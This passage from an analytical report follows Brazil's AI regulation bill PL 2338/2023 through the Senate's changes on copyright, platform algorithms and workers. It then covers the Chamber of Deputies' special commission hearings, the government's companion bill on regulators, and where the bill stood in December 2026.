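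Humberto Costa, a PT senator, compared creative work to the iron that a metal industry needs. He argued that companies had to pay for their raw material, and that some were training machines to reproduce the ability to compose music. The comparison is imperfect because training on a song does not use it up, but that difference does not affect his point about competition with the composer. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, read out the names of artists who supported the chapter, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. He said that no earlier law, not even Brazil's 2014 internet law, had given creators such protection.

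Marcos Rogério agreed that AI companies were violating creators' rights, but did not want the AI bill to deal with this. Brazil already had a copyright law, and he feared that courts would face two special laws with conflicting rules. He proposed changing the copyright law through a separate urgent bill, which Congress could pass at the same time. That would be tidier, but creators would depend on the deputies passing two bills instead of one. Congress could reduce the risk of conflict by stating in the AI bill which law prevails.

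### Recommendation algorithms and information integrity

Platforms gained the most from the December changes. Gomes removed their recommendation and distribution systems from the high-risk list after amendments by Marcos Rogério, Izalci Lucas and Mecias de Jesus. He also deleted risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, democracy and political pluralism from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses. The changes also removed a separate article on generative AI and information integrity, which Senado Federal links to the identification of foreseeable risks to basic rights and the environment.

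Gomes then added Article 77, from the amendment he accepted between 3 and 5 December, to prevent readings of the law that restrict free expression. In his written justification for the amendment, Marcos Rogério argued that only a clear statute may restrict speech and that lower-ranking rules must not interfere with it, especially where AI moderates or recommends content. Regulators would therefore find it hard to restore the deleted category on their own.

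Some of the language on information integrity survived. Article 2 still lists it as one of the bill's foundations, Article 4 defines it, and Article 42 still requires companies to report serious violations of it. Article 2 also still contains a phrase about reliable, accurate and consistent information, although Marcos Rogério read it out and told the commission that it was gone.

He mainly argued that nobody could be trusted to decide which information was reliable, and that the government might create a "ministry of truth". Costa called the disagreement artificial. He said he was concerned with the companies that produce information, not the people who spread it, and that someone who asks an AI system for an article should get one with sound facts. Senator Zenaide Maia described a deepfake that had used her face and voice to ask mayors for something, and said some of them had believed it.

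Costa's argument works better for generative AI than for recommendation algorithms, which mostly choose among things that other people have written. Marcos Rogério's objection is stronger against a regulator that judges whether statements are true than against the high-risk category, which would have required platforms to assess and document their systems' effects, not to remove particular posts. Gomes could have narrowed the entry further. Instead he removed it, which left some of the most widely used AI in Brazil outside the bill's main safeguards.

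### Workers

The protections for workers stayed, but they were modest. Gomes kept the guidelines for public policy and added the promotion of continuous training, in response to an amendment by Fabiano Contarato. SEESP's *Nota Legislativa PL 2338/2023* (2024), a note by an engineers' union, credited the version of 28 November with improving the labour provisions. Gomes then rejected an amendment to delete the guidelines on the grounds that they were too bureaucratic and likely to limit the use of AI. He also rejected amendments by Costa and Carvalho. In his view, the guidelines offered minimum guarantees and left the government to develop the policy. This answered the complaint about bureaucracy only because the guidelines put so little direct pressure on employers.

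Costa wanted an explicit right to human review for workers. He said that people who work through apps were already losing their accounts without knowing why, and that an algorithm could be set to select only white candidates or to dismiss someone for the slightest mistake. The general rules cover much of this, because hiring, promotion, dismissal and the evaluation of workers are high-risk uses, to which the right to human review applies.

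The original high-risk list included the distribution of tasks, but the Senate's does not. A delivery rider could probably demand a review if an app removed him because of an automated evaluation. If the app kept him on but sent him fewer orders, he would have a weaker case, although he could lose much of his income either way.

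## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025 to December 2026

The Senate sent PL 2338 to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, created a special commission on 4 April to report on it and named most of its members on 29 April. *Ato da Presidência* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) lists 34 seats for full members, four of them still empty. Bolsonaro's party, the PL, had six seats, more than any other party, and the federation led by the PT had five.

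The commission opened on 20 May with Luísa Canziani, of the PSD, as chair. Motta chose the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas, who had handled the tax reform, according to Congresso em Foco (2025). A special commission usually has 40 sittings of the full Chamber to finish its work, and the Chamber can extend the deadline. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set out hearings from June to September, with speakers grouped to balance each session. Ribeiro would then write his report and the commission would vote on it.

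### Who spoke at the hearings

Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, researchers at the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, followed all 12 hearings, up to 30 September. In *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), they sorted the speakers by sector and looked for ideas missing from the Senate's final report. Their figures cover 11 hearings because the one on 27 May dealt only with the work plan.

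| Sector | Average share of speakers | Highest share at one hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% | 66.7%, on national competitiveness |
| Government | 27.7% | 57.1%, on the structure of regulation |
| Civil society | 21.6% | 80%, on copyright |
| Academics and technical experts | 17.6% | 50%, on infrastructure |

The study gives the last group's average as 15%, but the average calculated from its figures for each hearing is 17.6%, which also brings the total to 100%.

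Companies and their associations were therefore the largest group, and the hearing on competitiveness included no academics or civil society groups. Their real share was probably higher, because the study counts associations of record companies and book publishers as civil society, as well as Conexis, which represents telecoms operators, at one hearing. Moving just those three speakers to the private sector would raise the sector's average share to about 38%. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two groups is unclear.

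They conclude that the debate favoured groups with more money and staff, and warn against letting corporate views take priority. The figures support the claim about access but cannot show whose arguments persuaded Ribeiro. Data Privacy Brasil had an interest in the outcome. One of its directors, Bruno Bioni, spoke at the June hearing on regulatory models, and the organisation proposed changes to the bill's wording (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

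### What they disagreed about

Industry speakers repeated many arguments made in the Senate, such as the burden of rigid rules on new developers. They also asked for a "safe harbour", under which regulators would presume that a company obeyed the law if it followed international technical standards. That would be a large concession, because the Senate's text lets good practice reduce a penalty but creates no such presumption.

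Some speakers wanted to regulate the underlying model separately from the products built on it, and compared the two to an engine and a car. The Senate's text already partly does this in its articles on general-purpose AI. Others disagreed about who should enforce the law. A new agency would cost more, but giving the work to the data protection authority, the ANPD, could overload it.

Public officials asked for lighter duties for small towns, which have few specialists. One proposal would treat AI in public services as high-risk only when it was highly autonomous. This would spare town halls some paperwork, but even a system with little autonomy can do serious harm if officials always approve its recommendations. Several private-sector speakers wanted the same rules for everyone.

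The study also found three subjects that the Senate had not explored in depth. The first was the role of the states, with Piauí presenting its own AI model. The second was public computing infrastructure that start-ups could share. The third was a proposal for digital bioethics committees, modelled on the committees that review medical research in Brazil, to assess AI in health care.

In September 2026 O Globo observed that Brazil's debate about AI stresses immediate harms over existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The same was true of the hearings, where speakers gave examples of discrimination, illegal content and abusive treatment of consumers. None of the main topics in the study concerns people losing control of AI.

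The commission held regional seminars from 10 October 2025. Canziani said they would cover successful uses of AI. Rodrigues and colleagues expected the commission's final report in December 2025.

### The government's bill on regulators

In December 2025, President Lula's government sent Congress another bill, PL 6237/2025, which would create the SIA, the system of regulators already described in PL 2338. Under Brazil's Constitution, only the president can propose laws that create bodies in the federal administration. If such a law starts with a senator, the courts can strike it down for a "defect of initiative". CGI.br (2026), the committee that sets guidelines for the internet in Brazil, says the government filed its bill to avoid that defect. The Senate's text of PL 2338 only authorises the government to create the SIA, perhaps for the same reason, but that wording might not have survived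 a court challenge.

The government also changed the design. Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, put the full text before the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB) and noted that it altered PL 2338's provisions. A new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD, would sit at the top. It would approve strategic guidelines for the regulators to carry out, and could require them to consider updating the list of high-risk uses. Under the council, the ANPD would keep much the same tasks as in the Senate's text.

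This would move power from the ANPD to ministers. The council would also have to promote the AI industry, so its members could face a conflict when a rule that protected the public slowed down a company they wanted to help. However, a council of ministers could settle disputes between regulators that the ANPD has no authority over. CGI.br welcomed the cooperative structure in both bills and spent most of its note arguing for a seat on one of the advisory committees.

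Under the new powers, a sector's regulator could require a qualified professional to take technical responsibility for a high-risk system before anyone put it on the market. The competition authority, Cade, could order the developer of such a system to open its training data during an investigation. Companies would also get some protection, because regulators would have to study the effects, hear the businesses and people concerned, and plan a transition period before classifying another use as high-risk.

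The government's bill, PL 6237, refers to high-risk uses and algorithmic impact assessments without defining them, because PL 2338 defines them. If Congress passed PL 6237 alone, the regulators would have few duties to enforce, but if it passed only PL 2338, a company could challenge their legal basis. Ribeiro therefore had to fit the two bills together and decide whether the ANPD would coordinate the system or work under a council of ministers.

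### Paying for training data

The Senate's copyright chapter caused some of the most heated arguments at the hearings. Publishers and cultural groups wanted to keep it. Most technology companies said it was impractical to license so many works in advance. They proposed letting copyright owners opt out electronically, for example through robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Any payment would then depend on the commercial use of what the AI produced, or go through a collective scheme.

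Sérgio Branco, a co-founder of the research institute ITS Rio, gave a more detailed criticism on 3 August 2026 to the Social Communication Council, which advises Congress. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he based his argument on the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, under which the law of the country where an author claims protection applies. A company could therefore train its model in a country that allowed this without payment, and a Brazilian author would have to bring any complaint there. Branco feared that Brazil would end up importing finished models, without payments to its authors or an AI industry of its own.

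Branco also argued that large companies could afford the licences but start-ups might not. He said the money would go to whoever owned the rights, often a publisher or record company, while the author could also lose work to the AI. In his view, journalists would gain little, because the expensive part of their work is finding out facts, which copyright does not protect. Branco did not want to drop payment altogether. He suggested easier terms for small developers, a clear way to opt out, and disclosure of the datasets used instead of a list of every work.

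The government defended payment for the use of copyrighted work. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reported that experts and officials at the hearing wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without preventing innovation. In September, Margareth Menezes, whom Lula appointed culture minister in 2023, and Marcos Alves de Souza, the ministry's copyright secretary, published *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado* (2026). The article called copyright an input that AI companies should pay for, and a guarantee for people who work and create.

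That addresses fairness but not Branco's point about training abroad, which Congress could address by charging companies that sell AI services in Brazil, wherever they trained their models. This would be close to the technology companies' idea of payment for commercial use. It would also be harder to administer, because someone would have to decide how much each song or article had contributed to a service.

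### Waiting for the Senate, then for the elections

On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, quotes him giving three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the deputies still had to talk to the Senate. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* also reported that he had made the vote conditional on agreement between the two houses.

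Motta had good reason to want a deal with the Senate, which has the final say on any changes. Gomes had used much the same argument for Viana's postponement in July 2024. Each house has now delayed the bill while waiting for an understanding with the other. But it is hard to negotiate over a text that does not exist yet, and of Motta's three reasons, the unfinished report was the one the Chamber most clearly controlled.

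By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections, as reported in Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies still had no general AI law to plan for, but they had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI in the campaign. Viana had also wanted to wait until after the elections in 2024, and his commission approved the bill two months after them, with the same senators still in office. In 2026 the deputies themselves were up for election, and their term had less than four months left after the election.

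Ribeiro's report had still not appeared on 3 August. Patrícia Blanco, who chairs the Social Communication Council, said its members were waiting "anxiously" to see what he had changed in the Senate's text. Ribeiro has given only general indications. At a forum in Lisbon in June, he called for a "living law" (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). The phrase suggests rules that can change with the technology. In August, during the campaign, he said Brazil must not miss its opportunity in the digital economy (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026). Neither remark makes clear who would regulate AI or whether companies would pay for training data.

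### Other AI bills in the Chamber

Meanwhile, the Chamber's science and technology committee advanced narrower bills. In June it approved one on the rights of consumers who use AI. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits for discrimination. In August the committee approved PL 6706/2025, by Deputy Amom Mandel. Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* explains that it would amend Brazil's 2014 internet law so that the data protection rules also cover data used by AI systems. One Chamber committee also approved a rival AI bill, PL 2668/2025, that month.

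The consumer bill overlaps with PL 2338 on human review. Passing small bills would be quicker, and a deputy could support one without taking a side on copyright. But Congress would then have to make several laws consistent. The consumer and data bills also would not replace PL 2338's bans or its duties for general-purpose models.

### The position in December 2026

On 19 November the government listed AI regulation among its priorities for the rest of the year, along with quotas for streaming services. The bill was still waiting for a vote in the Chamber, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026). No vote had been reported by 5 December. Congress's working year ends on 22 December, so the deputies have little more than two weeks. If they amend the bill, the Senate would still have to vote on the amended text.

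The legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's internal rules shelve many unfinished bills at that point but exempt those that came from the Senate, such as PL 2338, or from the executive, such as PL 6237. The special commission would end with the legislature, as all temporary committees do. The Chamber's next president could set up a new commission with a new rapporteur, or take the bill straight to the full Chamber if the deputies agreed to treat it as urgent. The new deputies could use the records of the 2025 hearings but would not have to adopt Ribeiro's work.

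### Viana after the Senate vote

Viana had no formal role once the bill reached the Chamber. From August 2025, his main job was chairing a joint inquiry by both houses into fraudulent deductions from pensions paid by the social security institute, INSS. He also left Podemos and returned to the PSD.

Viana lost his bid for re-election on 4 October 2026, coming third with 17.46% of the vote in Minas Gerais, which was electing two senators. His term ends on 31 January 2027, the same day as the legislature. If the deputies amend the bill after that, he will not be in the Senate to vote on their changes.
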